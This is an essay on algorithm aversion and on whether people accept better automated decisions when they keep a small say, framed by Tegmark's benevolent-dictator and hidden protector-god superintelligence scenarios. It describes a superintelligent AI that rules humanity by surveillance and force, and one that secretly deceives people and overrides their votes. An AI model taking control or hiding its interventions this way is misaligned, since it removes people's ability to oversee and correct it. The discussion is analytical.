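# Algorithm aversion and the wish to keep control over better automated decisions

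## What is an open guardian, and what could it mean to keep some control over one?

An open guardian is a superintelligent AI that protects humanity and whose existence and power people know about. A hidden guardian protects humanity without people knowing it. Both are imagined cases that help in thinking about what people should want from machines far more capable than themselves. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) defines superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level".

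Taking the open guardian seriously means assuming that somebody builds such a system, that nobody can overpower it, and that its goals are good for people. All three assumptions are disputed. If they hold, the people under its protection would live with something that decides better than they do on almost every matter, and they would know it. People already face this situation on a much smaller scale whenever an algorithm forecasts or decides better than they can. Psychologists of judgement use "algorithm" broadly to mean any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a forecast or decision by a fixed or learned procedure. People often turn down an algorithm's help, but many accept it once they can change the result a little. Both habits are relevant to whether a guardian should reveal itself at all.

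### Ruling openly or hiding

The best-known descriptions of the two guardians come from Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of the arrival of advanced AI, two of which involve a guardian with good intentions.

In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligence runs the world and enforces strict rules. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a world where everybody knows that the AI is in charge and "most people view this as a good thing". Poverty and disease are gone and crime is nearly gone, partly because everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors to suit different tastes, with one for learning, one for art, several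 for the various religions and one for people who want to grow their own food. Residents can move between sectors. A few rules apply everywhere, including bans on harming others, making weapons and building a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add local rules. A person who breaks a local rule can usually choose between the punishment and permanent exile from the sector.

Tegmark imagines some people who wish humans had more freedom to shape their own society but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others resent the AI's limits on family size. A larger group finds life pleasant but pointless, because the AI has already made every discovery they might work towards and will give them anything they ask for.

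The "protector god" raises human happiness by, in Conn's wording, "intervening only in ways that preserve our feeling of control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that a protector god watching over the world before the Second World War could have given Hitler a fatal stroke. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would put down to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention in their sleep. The dictator supplies food, safety and pleasure flawlessly, but the protector god aims to meet a higher human need, the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose.

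Tegmark says the protector god must let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal its existence. He compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew of German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only a fraction of the warnings to protect their secret. Secrecy also limits people to technology they can reinvent and understand with a few hints, which is much poorer than what the AI has worked out, whereas the dictator can give people all the technology it has developed.

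The two scenarios also differ in how much the AI intervenes. The dictator is open and heavy-handed, while the protector god is hidden and intervenes little, so a reader who prefers the protector god may be reacting to the dictator's bracelets rather than its openness. Tegmark remarks that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI" resembles the protector god except that it doesn't hide. An open guardian could likewise be known to everyone, intervene sparingly, and leave most decisions to people.

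According to Tegmark, the advantage of a hidden guardian over a light-handed open one is that people feel freer, which makes them happier overall, enough to outweigh the suffering that secrecy allows. This is a claim about human psychology, and it could be false. If people cannot bear to live under a decision-maker they know to be their superior, a guardian has a reason to hide. That reason weakens if a small say in its decisions is enough to make it bearable, because an open guardian could then preserve much of the feeling of control without leaving anyone to drown to protect a secret. The experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) give some reason to take this possibility seriously, because people chose an imperfect algorithm considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts.

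Psychology can answer only part of the question. A vote would do little for the people in Tegmark's dictatorship who are bored because nothing is left to discover. Anyone who objects to a hidden guardian because it deceives the people it protects will still object, whatever the experiments show. The scenarios are also not evidence about how people would feel, since Tegmark simply stipulates that most of the dictator's subjects approve of it.

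### How much control is some control?

"A small say" can mean very different things, as thermostats show. Someone who turns up the dial at home gets a warmer house. This is effective control, the power to change the outcomes that matter to the person who holds it. A hotel guest may have a dial that moves the temperature only a degree or two either side of a setting the management has chosen. This is bounded control, the power to change an outcome only within narrow limits set by someone or something else. The office thermostat may do nothing. Smithsonian Magazine calls it "likely an empty promise", there to keep staff from ringing the landlord or the heating engineer. A dial like that gives sham control, as does any button, setting or vote that has no effect on the outcome.

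Sham control is common. According to CNN, only about 100 of the 1,000 buttons at New York's pedestrian crossings work. Ellen Langer, the Harvard psychologist who pioneered the idea of an "illusion of control", told CNN that pressing a button that doesn't work still tends to feel better than doing nothing.

Bounded and sham control together make up nominal control, a say that changes little or nothing. The grade of control a person has depends on what they care about as well as on the mechanism. Suppose a religious woman living in Tegmark's dictatorship wants above all to live among fellow believers. She can move to a religious sector, so the right to choose a sector gives her effective control over that outcome. Her neighbour wants a fifth child, which is against the AI's population policy, and moving to another sector would not help him.

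A guardian that hides can also give people sham control without their being able to find out. Under the protector god, people still hold elections, and these presumably work for most purposes, since the AI mostly lets people make their own decisions. But if voters chose a government bent on nuclear war, the AI would secretly prevent the war, so their control over that one matter would be a sham. This would be harder for an open guardian. It could ignore the result of a vote, but to keep people from noticing, it would have to deceive them about the vote while being honest about itself.

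Nominal control raises two separate questions. The first is whether it makes a guardian bearable, so that people who have it would accept the arrangement, resent it less, and perhaps even feel in charge. Experiments and experience can help answer this. The second is whether nominal control is hollow, meaning that it lacks what makes control worth having. Measuring people's contentment cannot settle this question, because the answer depends on what control is for.

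People's satisfaction with a form of control may not match its worth. An office worker who never learns that her thermostat doesn't work may be satisfied with it for twenty years, and one can still think she had nothing worth having. Conversely, a citizen might find a narrow veto over the guardian's plans insulting, and then use it once to stop something he would have hated. Some philosophers would call even a contented population unfree. On Philip Pettit's theory of domination, people are unfree if they are subject to a power to interfere in their choices that they do not control, even if it is never used. Others would think a say in decisions is enough if it eases people's minds and has few drawbacks.

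### Where the evidence began

Nobody has lived under a guardian, so the evidence has to come from people faced with simpler systems that make better decisions than they do. The oldest of these were formulas. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Grove and Meehl (1996) believe it was the first study to compare forecasts of behaviour made by formula with those made by human judgment (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his age and his earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable signs for success on parole. Prison psychiatrists gave their own opinions of the same men.

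The American psychologist Paul Meehl retold the result in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the book that made the comparison famous. Meehl calls a forecast "clinical" if an expert forms it in the head and "statistical" if it comes from a formula or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the book's figures for two of the psychiatrists. When they predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. They had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, whereas the count covered everyone.

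In another of Meehl's cases, a clerk and experienced counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had the same two numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. Despite this extra information, the counsellors only matched the equation for the women and did worse for the men. The equation's forecasts correlated with the actual grades at 0.70 for the women and 0.45 for the men, while the counsellors' correlated at 0.69 and 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement).

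A third study bears more directly on keeping some control. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students, and on average their errors were larger than those of a two-variable equation. Counsellors who saw the equation's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the equation alone. This effect was only borderline statistically significant, but it was an early hint that letting people adjust a better forecast may make it less accurate. More encouragingly, weak forecasters did as well as good ones once they could consult the statistical table.

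Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strict the selection was, and in all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as accurate as the expert's or better. Grove and Meehl later withdrew the exception because errors in its statistics had made the clinicians look more accurate when the two methods had tied. Meehl was cautious at the time because nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, return to crime or recovery from severe mental illness, and he thought too little was known about how skilled the experts were.

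Studies over the next four decades supported the same conclusion. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies on human health and behaviour and found that formal methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formal method was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies. Grove and Meehl had earlier sorted the same body of work by a slightly different rule, which counted a gap as a clear win if it was comparable to 60 per cent correct against 50. The formula won 64 times and the human 8 times, with 64 ties. In most of the studies, the humans had more information than the formula. The eight studies that favoured the humans had no field or profession in common, and years of experience made little difference.

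These results are out of date as a measure of what machines can do, since they concern tallies, equations and early computer programs, and the average advantage was modest. In nearly half the studies, a professional who ignored the formula lost no accuracy, though the formula was generally cheaper. A guardian would outperform people by a far wider margin, and it would make decisions rather than only forecasts. How people reacted to the work is of more lasting interest.

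Meehl's book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl wrote that most professionals still relied on their own judgement. Meehl had suggested several reasons ten years earlier. Some colleagues had never heard of the evidence, and some feared for their jobs. Others had built their self-image on their skill at prediction, or felt that forecasting a person's actions with an equation treated that person as a thing. The list is shrewd, but it rests on Meehl's acquaintance with the profession, and the people it describes had livelihoods and reputations to defend, so it does less to explain people who have no such stake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave that name to the choice of a human forecaster over a better algorithm. They complained that most explanations of it still came from anecdote, and they began to test one of them, that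 people give up on an algorithm once they have seen it make a mistake.

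## Do people reject a better algorithm after seeing it make mistakes?

Many people reject a better algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't. The model was more accurate than they were, and most of those who could compare the two had seen it perform better. But people who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes are often glad to use it, and some prefer its advice to another person's.

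Dietvorst and colleagues introduce their idea with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to work to avoid a traffic jam, arrives 20 minutes late and learns that the jam wasn't so bad. Most people would go on trusting their own judgement after this mistake, but many would hesitate to follow a satnav that had made it. The researchers suspected that this double standard explained much of algorithm aversion, and they ran five studies to test this.

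### Betting on a model or a person

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read the degrees, test scores, work experience and other details of real former MBA students, and forecast how successful each had been compared with classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the student's first employer and career progress two years later. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts.

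The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third, the "model-and-human" group, made their own forecasts and saw the model's beside them. The control group made no practice forecasts and saw none from the model.

Everyone then had ten more students to forecast. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast that fell within five percentiles of the truth.

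The other four studies varied this design. In one, everyone saw both forecasters, and the researchers tried three rules for paying the bonus. Two studies ran online with a new task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. People made ten practice forecasts and then one that counted toward a bonus. In the last study, people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study.

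| Study | People | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Humans' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students' success | Oneself | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students' success | Oneself | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers by state | Oneself | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers by state | Oneself | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
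| 4 | 354 | MBA students' success | A stranger | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles |

The table gives errors for the forecasts that could earn a bonus. When practice rounds are included, humans had 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about MBA students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. People stood to earn more by betting on the model, whatever they had seen beforehand.

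In all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model make smaller errors. They were still among the people least likely to choose it. Seeing a human's forecasts didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human, although the human's mistakes were larger.

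The effect remained clear in three of the four studies even when the researchers left out the minority who saw the human outperform the algorithm. In the smaller airline study, the remaining difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had seen weaker results in some similar, earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with more than a thousand people and found a clear effect.

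People's opinion of themselves seems to matter as well as their opinion of the model. In the study with three payment rules, some people earned a dollar for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than landing within five. They bet on the model less often than the others did. Their confidence in the model was about the same, but the easier target had made them more confident in themselves. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this compares separate experiments.

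### What a mistake does to confidence

The researchers asked people to rate their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model perform gave it about 3.1 on average, and people who had seen it gave it about 2.6. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong didn't significantly change people's confidence in themselves. The other studies followed the same pattern, except that confidence in the human fell in the last one, where the human was a stranger.

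After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, yet most of them bet on the human. Most people chose the model only if they trusted it more than the human, so even a modest loss of confidence could be enough to change their bet. Confidence didn't fully explain their choices, because among people who trusted the model less than the human, those who had seen it perform were especially unlikely to bet on it. The researchers suggest that a confidence rating may not capture all of people's distaste for a model they have seen make mistakes.

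People's beliefs about learning may explain why a mistake counts more heavily against a model than against a human. In response to some exploratory questions, participants said the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, while humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could reasonably see a model's error as a permanent fault but expect to learn from their own. The researchers didn't test whether these beliefs caused anyone's choice.

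An older explanation is that people want perfect forecasts, so they gamble on a human who might get the answer exactly right, even though they accept that a model will do better on average. The larger airline study provides a test of this. People in the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly, compared with 16.7 for themselves. The model actually got 6.0 right and the humans 2.2.

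These expectations were unrealistically high, so anyone who watched the model would be disappointed. But the desire for perfection can't explain why people then turned to the human. In every group, people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, so anyone hoping for one should have bet on the model. Seeing the model err also made people less likely to bet on it even when they rated its chances of perfection above their own. Of these people, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had.

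Seeing an algorithm err makes people less likely to use it, but this difference of eight points is modest, and most people in this subgroup still bet on the model. People also became more realistic about themselves. After practice, they expected to rank about 8 states perfectly instead of 17. Those who watched the model cut their expectations of it by a similar proportion, from about 30 to 15. Only their confidence in the model fell significantly. They were right to lose some faith in it, since they had started with far too much, but it was a mistake to turn to a forecaster whose errors were about twice as large.

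### Preferring algorithms before they fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. Their title has become the name for the tendency to give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. They measured it by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and letting them revise the estimate. The weight a person gives to the advice is then

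weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, receives advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 150, the advice has a weight of 43%, because the guess moved 10 of a possible 23 pounds. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0%, and adopting it completely gives 100%.

In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. They all received the same advice, the average of many earlier guesses, but some read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. On average, people moved their estimates 30% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from other people and 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm. The pattern was similar when people predicted where songwould place in the charts (21% against 37%) and even how attractive, funny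 and enjoyable someone would find a possible date (26% against 38%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to guess the result of the dating experiment. On average, they predicted that people would prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured what people think of an algorithm at the start, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people watch it err. Logg and colleagues repeated Dietvorst's airline task without the practice round, so people chose between forecasters without knowing how either had performed. Among those choosing between the model and another participant, 88% bet on the model, as did 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. In Dietvorst's studies, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred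 the model or were roughly indifferent.

The gap between 88% and 66% also shows that some apparent distrust of algorithms is trust in oneself. People were equally confident in the model whether they compared it with themselves or with a stranger, but they thought better of their own forecasts than of a stranger's. A study that offers people only a choice between an algorithm and their own judgement can't separate distrust of the algorithm from trust in themselves.

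Appreciating algorithmic advice didn't mean that people used it well. In a further experiment, people learned that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 others. To be as accurate as possible, they should have replaced their own estimate with the algorithm's, but on average they moved only about a third of the way towards it. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 people working in US national security and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and among those who received algorithmic advice, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

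People do not always reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment by Dijkstra in which people working on logic problems kept favouring a computer's arguments over a human's after seeing the computer err.

### What hundreds of results add up to

Researchers have pooled the many studies that compare reactions to AI and to humans. They usually express the difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a negative d means that people favoured humans. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

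Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effect sizes from about 76,000 people and found an average effect of −0.21, a small aversion to AI. Results varied so widely that, according to their published statistical output, a new study could be expected to find an effect anywhere from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation). The average effect was −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and practically zero when it was an ordinary person. People also reacted less negatively to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05) than to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28), which fits the finding that they accept an algorithm more readily when they can modify its forecasts.

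Aversion has shrunk over time, though not steadily. The average was −0.33 in studies before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–14, −0.42 in 2015–19 and −0.12 from 2020 on. In the most recent period, people's judgements of competence and performance no longer favoured humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still did. People may have come to accept that AI is good at a task without becoming equally willing to hand it over to AI. The newest publications in the data are from 2023, so the analysis doesn't cover attitudes to the far more capable systems that followed.

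In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that people's preference for an AI or a human depends on whether they think the AI is more capable and whether they think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Their 442 effect sizes, from about 82,000 people, support this. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

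People may not prefer an AI just because it seems more capable. In Qin and colleagues' supplementary analyses, people still preferred humans when the AI seemed more capable but the task seemed to need a personal approach (d = −0.43 with outliers removed). Some of Meehl's colleagues had objected to equations on similar grounds.

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest towards robots (−0.83), whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. Only 13 of Zehnle's 440 effect sizes concerned robots, which may explain the disagreement. The evidence for the broader trend is stronger. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 effect sizes and also found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest collection, with 943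 effect sizes from marketing, and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

We can learn little from these averages about how people react to mistakes. Nine in ten of the effect sizes Zehnle and colleagues collected came from studies that presented the AI only in text, and only about one in eight came from studies that gave people a real incentive to choose well. Like Logg's participants, most were probably reacting to the idea of an AI rather than to one they had watched succeed and fail.

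### Mistakes by current AI systems

A few recent experiments use generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The researchers arranged for it to fail one, three or five times. People then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

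Errors did put people off, but their bids for the tool fell by less than its value did. If the tool worked as well for them as in the demonstration, using it was worth an average of 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. People undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one, perhaps because they had to write the instructions themselves and weren't sure they could. The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to be especially off-putting, since a human would find those easy, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People couldn't bid for a human instead, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they judge AI more harshly than they judge each other.

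Other recent work finds little aversion to begin with. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for answers from humans. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation to charity with a human adviser or a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They rated the LLM as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. But people who talked to the LLM gave the same amount as those who talked to a human or received no advice, so people who think well of an adviser don't necessarily follow its advice.

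### When nobody sees the errors

Dietvorst and colleagues reasoned that if visible mistakes turn people against an algorithm, people would be much more willing to use one when its errors go unseen, when its forecasts are nearly perfect, or when the algorithm itself is hidden, as it often is from patients whose doctor uses one. Their example of near-perfect forecasts was Nate Silver's election model, which won over many doubters in 2012 by calling all 50 states correctly.

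In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't see an AI's errors. Students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the LLM always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

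The assistant's record mattered only when the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In that case, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 95% of students in the fifth conversation, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. When the students didn't learn the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The fifth question in those experiments was one the student felt unsure about. In a further experiment with 420 students, the researchers instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the LLM argued for the wrong answer. Students who had received feedback accepted the wrong answer 67% of the time from a previously reliable assistant and 21% of the time from a previously unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

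Students' trust in the LLM started high and fell only when they learned of its mistakes. This matches the findings of Dietvorst and Logg, but it also shows the danger of concealing errors, since an algorithm whose errors stay hidden may be popular whether or not it is any good. People trusted Dietvorst's model less than it deserved, while the students who received no feedback trusted an assistant that deserved no trust.

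Jones and colleagues also compared LLMs with human advisers. People followed the LLMs 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Having a perfect record, rather than being right half the time, made a bigger difference to how often people followed the LLMs than the humans. This could mean that people punish a machine's mistakes more than a person's, as Dietvorst found, or that they give a machine more credit for being right. People may also have followed the LLMs more often overall because the LLMs argued well, since in the experiment with the most confident answers, a full conversation changed far more minds than just stating the answer.

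### When the algorithm is far better

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested an algorithm many times more accurate than people. They assumed that with a large enough advantage, people would use an algorithm even after seeing it err. But the algorithms used in practice rarely had a larger advantage over people than the ones in their studies, so they thought the question might not be urgent.

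The question is more urgent now that an AI system has outperformed physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, 36%. The physicians were wrong almost four times as often as the AI. In the airline studies, the humans' errors were about twice as large as the model's. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

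The study measured accuracy, not acceptance, so it doesn't show whether patients or doctors would take the AI's diagnosis over a physician's. There is reason to expect that a bigger advantage would increase acceptance. Dietvorst's participants usually did bet on the model when they were more confident in it than in the human, and people should notice a wide enough gap in performance. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was strong when the AI performed worse than the human (−0.53), weaker when they performed equally well (−0.23) and indistinguishable from zero when the AI performed better (−0.11). That last figure comes from only 35 effect sizes, and it suggests indifference rather than a preference for the AI.

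Some features of medicine also make people less willing to accept algorithms. Patients may want a doctor to treat them as individuals, and Qin and colleagues found that people who want such treatment prefer humans even to a more capable AI. Medical decisions can also have high stakes. *When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognizably better than a human expert when the decision was especially important. Zehnle and colleagues also found more aversion on average for high-stakes tasks (−0.28) than for low-stakes ones (−0.17), though the difference could be due to chance.

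An AI that diagnoses 83% of hard cases correctly still misses about one in six. A patient whose illness it missed would know about that mistake, but would probably never learn how many other patients it had diagnosed correctly or whether a physician would have done better. Dietvorst's participants had an easier comparison because they could see both forecasters' errors, yet most of those who had seen the model's forecasts still bet on the human.

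## Does a small power to change the algorithm's output make people accept it?

In most experiments, people are more likely to accept an algorithm if they can slightly change its output. In five experiments, people chose between their own forecasts and those of a better algorithm. Between a third and a half chose the algorithm when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 69–76% when they could change each forecast a little. The size of the permitted change hardly seems to matter, at least within the range researchers have tried. The reason for the effect is less clear. People may want some control over the algorithm, or they may simply see that a forecast they can correct is a better option than one they can't.

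The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They had earlier found that errors put people off using a model, which is a problem because nearly every useful model errs. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they tested whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts would make them more willing to use it. They knew from older research that such adjustments often make forecasts worse, but they thought a small loss of accuracy might be acceptable if it got people to use the model at all.

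### From ten percentiles down to two

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardized maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, including family background, favourite subject and how many of the student's friends weren't going to college. They read that a statistical model used the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn a $5 bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and the bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error.

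The researchers divided people at random into four groups. People in the first group chose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they couldn't change, and 32% chose the model. In the second, anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In the third, anyone who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. People in the fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student and could follow it or ignore it, without having to choose between the model's forecasts and their own at the start.

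People did not use all of their freedom to change the model's forecasts. Those who accepted the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved its forecasts by 4.7 percentiles on average. Those who accepted it when they could overrule ten forecasts overruled 8.5 on average, and only 39% overruled all ten, as Dietvorst and colleagues reported in an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

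Study 2 repeated the task online with 816 people and three different limits on how much they could change the model's output. When people could not change the output at all, 47% chose to use the model. That share rose to 71% when they could change it by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance. Tightening the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 therefore had no detectable effect on people's willingness to use the model, though it may have had a slight one.

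Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5. Someone who thinks the model has badly underrated a student can raise a forecast of 60 only to 62. Even so, people didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.0 on average, so one would expect people with a limit of 5 or 2 to use nearly all of it each time. They moved forecasts by only 2.6 and 1.3 on average, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps people took the limit as a hint about how large a sensible correction would be.

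### After a round of forecasts

Everyone in the first two studies chose a method before trying it. People might accept a method but then find it annoying to use, or like it less once they learn how far off the forecasts were. Study 3 tested this with 818 people online, who made two rounds of ten forecasts.

In the first round, people had no choice of method. Half watched the model's forecasts go through unchanged, a quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust as much as they liked. People then rated their method, learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with adjustments, which were limited for some people and unlimited for others.

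People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with their method than people who couldn't. Those with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Boredom may explain some of the difference, because the people without any control had nothing to do but look at each forecast. They were only slightly less confident that the method had performed well, and that gap could be due to chance.

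After learning about the errors, more than 80% of people in every group still chose to use the model in some form in the second round. Of those who had worked under the 10-percentile limit, 53% chose it again, and of those who had adjusted freely, 51% chose to do so again. The limit doesn't seem to have become annoying with use, although ten forecasts is a short trial.

In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it alone, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change it. The first group also thought better of the model relative to themselves. So a little control may make some people accept an algorithm enough to give that control up. The researchers note another possible reason for these differences. The people who had only watched the model hadn't made any forecasts, so they hadn't been reminded how hard the task was and may have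 overestimated their own abilities.

### What the adjustments cost

A limit on adjustment also limits the harm that adjusting can do. Suppose the model forecasts *m* for a student, a person changes this to *f*, and the true result is *t*. If no adjustment can be larger than *k*, then

|*f* − *t*| ≤ |*f* − *m*| + |*m* − *t*| ≤ *k* + |*m* − *t*|.

A person's error is at most the model's error plus the distance between their two forecasts. If people can move the model's forecast by at most *k*, their error for each student can exceed the model's by at most *k*. The same limit applies to their average error, however foolishly they adjust the forecasts. An open guardian that gave people bounded control over a measurable outcome could likewise limit in advance how much worse their changes could make it.

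In the second round of Study 3, the average error was 17.90 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments to the model, 18.20 for people who used the model alone, 20.25 for people who adjusted it freely, and 24.50 for people who relied on their own forecasts. The model alone therefore beat people's own forecasts by 6.3 percentiles. With any limit on adjustments tighter than that, people who adjusted the model would still beat people who ignored it, even if they moved every forecast as far as possible in the wrong direction.

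A limit of 10 percentiles gives no such guarantee, but people did much better than the worst case. Their error was slightly lower than the model's, though the difference could be due to chance. Small adjustments do little harm even when people make them with no skill. Suppose someone moves a forecast by 5 percentiles and picks the right direction half the time. If the model is off by 20, the new error is either 15 or 25, which still averages 20. If the model is off by 2, the new error is either 3 or 7, which averages 5. Random adjustments of 5 percentiles raise the average error only when the model is already within 5 percentiles of the truth, and a model that is off by 17.5 on average will often be further away than that. People who could adjust freely made larger changes, 7.7 percentiles on average against 5.0 under the limit, and they did worse.

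Adjustment can also make a group more accurate by persuading more people to use the model. The average error of a whole group is

(share who use the model × their error) + (share who don't × their error).

If uptake matched Study 2 and errors matched Study 3, a group offered an unchangeable model would have an average error of 21.5 percentiles (0.47 × 18.20 + 0.53 × 24.50). A group that could adjust the model's output by up to 10 would have an average error of 19.8 (0.71 × 17.90 + 0.29 × 24.50).

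The same sum shows how much damage the adjustments could do before they cancelled out the benefit. Let *p* be the share who use the model when they can't change it and *q* the share who use it when they can. Let *H* be the error of people's own forecasts, *M* the model's error and *d* the extra error that adjusting adds. Letting people adjust then makes the group more accurate as long as

*q* × *d* < (*q* − *p*) × (*H* − *M*).

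With the 10-percentile limit this is 0.71 × *d* < 0.24 × 6.3, so the adjustments could add about 2.1 percentiles of error before the group did worse than before. With the 2-percentile limit the break-even point is just under 2 percentiles. No one could add more than 2, so the group would do about as well as before even if everyone always made the most harmful adjustment allowed.

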